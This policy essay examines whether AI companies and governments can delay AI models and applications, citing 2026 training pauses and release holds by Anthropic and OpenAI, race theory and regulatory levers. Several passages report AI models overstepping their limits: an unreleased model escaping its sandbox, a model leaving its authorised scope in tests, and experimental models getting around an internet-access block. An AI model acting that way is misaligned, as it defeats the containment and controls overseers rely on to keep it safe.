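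The model fits a contest over military AI better than a market for chatbots. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. A chatbot maker that launches second still sells subscriptions, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. But it also has less reason for restraint. The laggard in the model waits because a disaster would hurt it too, while a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few hours bears very little of the resulting harm. I therefore expect rivals to replace a delayed consumer product even without much enmity.

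States may be able to change the incentives to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country shouldn't treat its rival's decision as fixed, because its own choice affects whether the rival races. They are responding to the usual case for racing, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

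### What companies delayed in 2026

In 2026, companies held back AI at different stages of development and release. Delaying a model's training delays the capability itself. Delaying a model's release doesn't change when the capability exists, but it postpones everything outsiders could build on the model. Withholding a feature removes some uses and leaves the rest available. Withholding a product affects only one application.

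Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the formula above, since a company without a lead achieves little by pausing alone.

OpenAI has delayed both training and releases. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model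 had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also stopped training again after experimental models got around a block on internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to bring in independent evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and Axios reported that President Trump had rejected new guardrails.

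On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

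| Decision | What the company held back | Length | Date it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds Mythos, February | A model's general release | About four months | Release |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, September | A feature | Open-ended | Release, for some uses |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A model's release | Open-ended | Release |
| OpenAI stops training, September | Training | 11 days | Capability |
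| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | Training | At least six weeks | Capability |
| OpenAI plans to cut off Cursor, November | One application's supply of models | Never took effect | None |

Only the last row describes a decision about a particular application. OpenAI had planned to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, because OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies instead agreed on stronger protections, and that OpenAI would offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses.

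These decisions show that companies can delay dangerous models and features for weeks or months, but none of them held back an application because it protected too little. They are therefore better evidence that companies can give defenders a tool first than that they can withhold chatbots. Many people who want frontier AI development to slow down don't want applications to slow down. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a comment that almost everyone who signed a letter on the subject wants better chatbots, medicine and science.

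It is also unclear how much the delays slowed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The author still believes that something was delayed, because the company had already told investors about a delay in October, in a filing where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile released new models in September and November.

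WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a year in which six weeks were lost completely would bring about as much progress as 21 months at the earlier pace.

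Under Anthropic's other new rule, the company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The rule might matter more if it became law, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer produced a new generation every four months and all its capabilities work had to wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

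### Did rivals fill the gap?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, a delay by one company does let others catch up. But he had an interest in showing that caution had hurt Anthropic, and his remark doesn't show that any rival sped up, since rivals that kept to their existing plans would also have narrowed the gap.

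Google's releases are even weaker evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic postponed its training. Preparing a frontier model takes months, so Google had probably planned these launches before it knew of the delay. Anthropic's postponed model also wouldn't have been on sale by November, so there was no gap in the market yet.

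Better evidence would show a rival changing its schedule after learning of a delay, or customers moving their spending because a product was missing. Evaluators inside the companies could look for such schedule changes, but thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

### What governments can move

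A government can apply a delay to every company in its market at once, which no single developer can do. It can also pay for tools that companies neglect. Four levers affect the timing of particular applications.

Procurement can bring adoption forward, because a large first customer gives a developer revenue and a reason to meet official security rules. The British government's use of Mantic's AI forecasts is a small example.

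Funding can get the tool itself built sooner. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, that paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Such contests are most useful where there are few buyers, as is the case among the volunteers who maintain this software.

Licensing can delay an application until it passes a test. In the United States, many AI tools that help diagnose disease already need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before their makers can sell them. Amodei proposes a similar system for frontier models that would let agencies block a model's release or its use inside the company that built it. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and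 Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Both proposals target the most capable models, so they probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot built on an older model.

Liability works through the cost of being sued. The companion chatbot company Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, after several families had sued it over harm to their children. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor. Liability works for harms that a victim can trace to a product. It gives a company no reason to delay a video generator whose main danger is that its revenue pays for a larger model, because no court could connect sales of the generator to a later catastrophe.

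New laws may also come too late. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. If the acute risk period is short, governments will have to rely mainly on the budgets, contracts and regulators they already have, so they will find it easier to speed up a pathogen monitor than to delay a chatbot.
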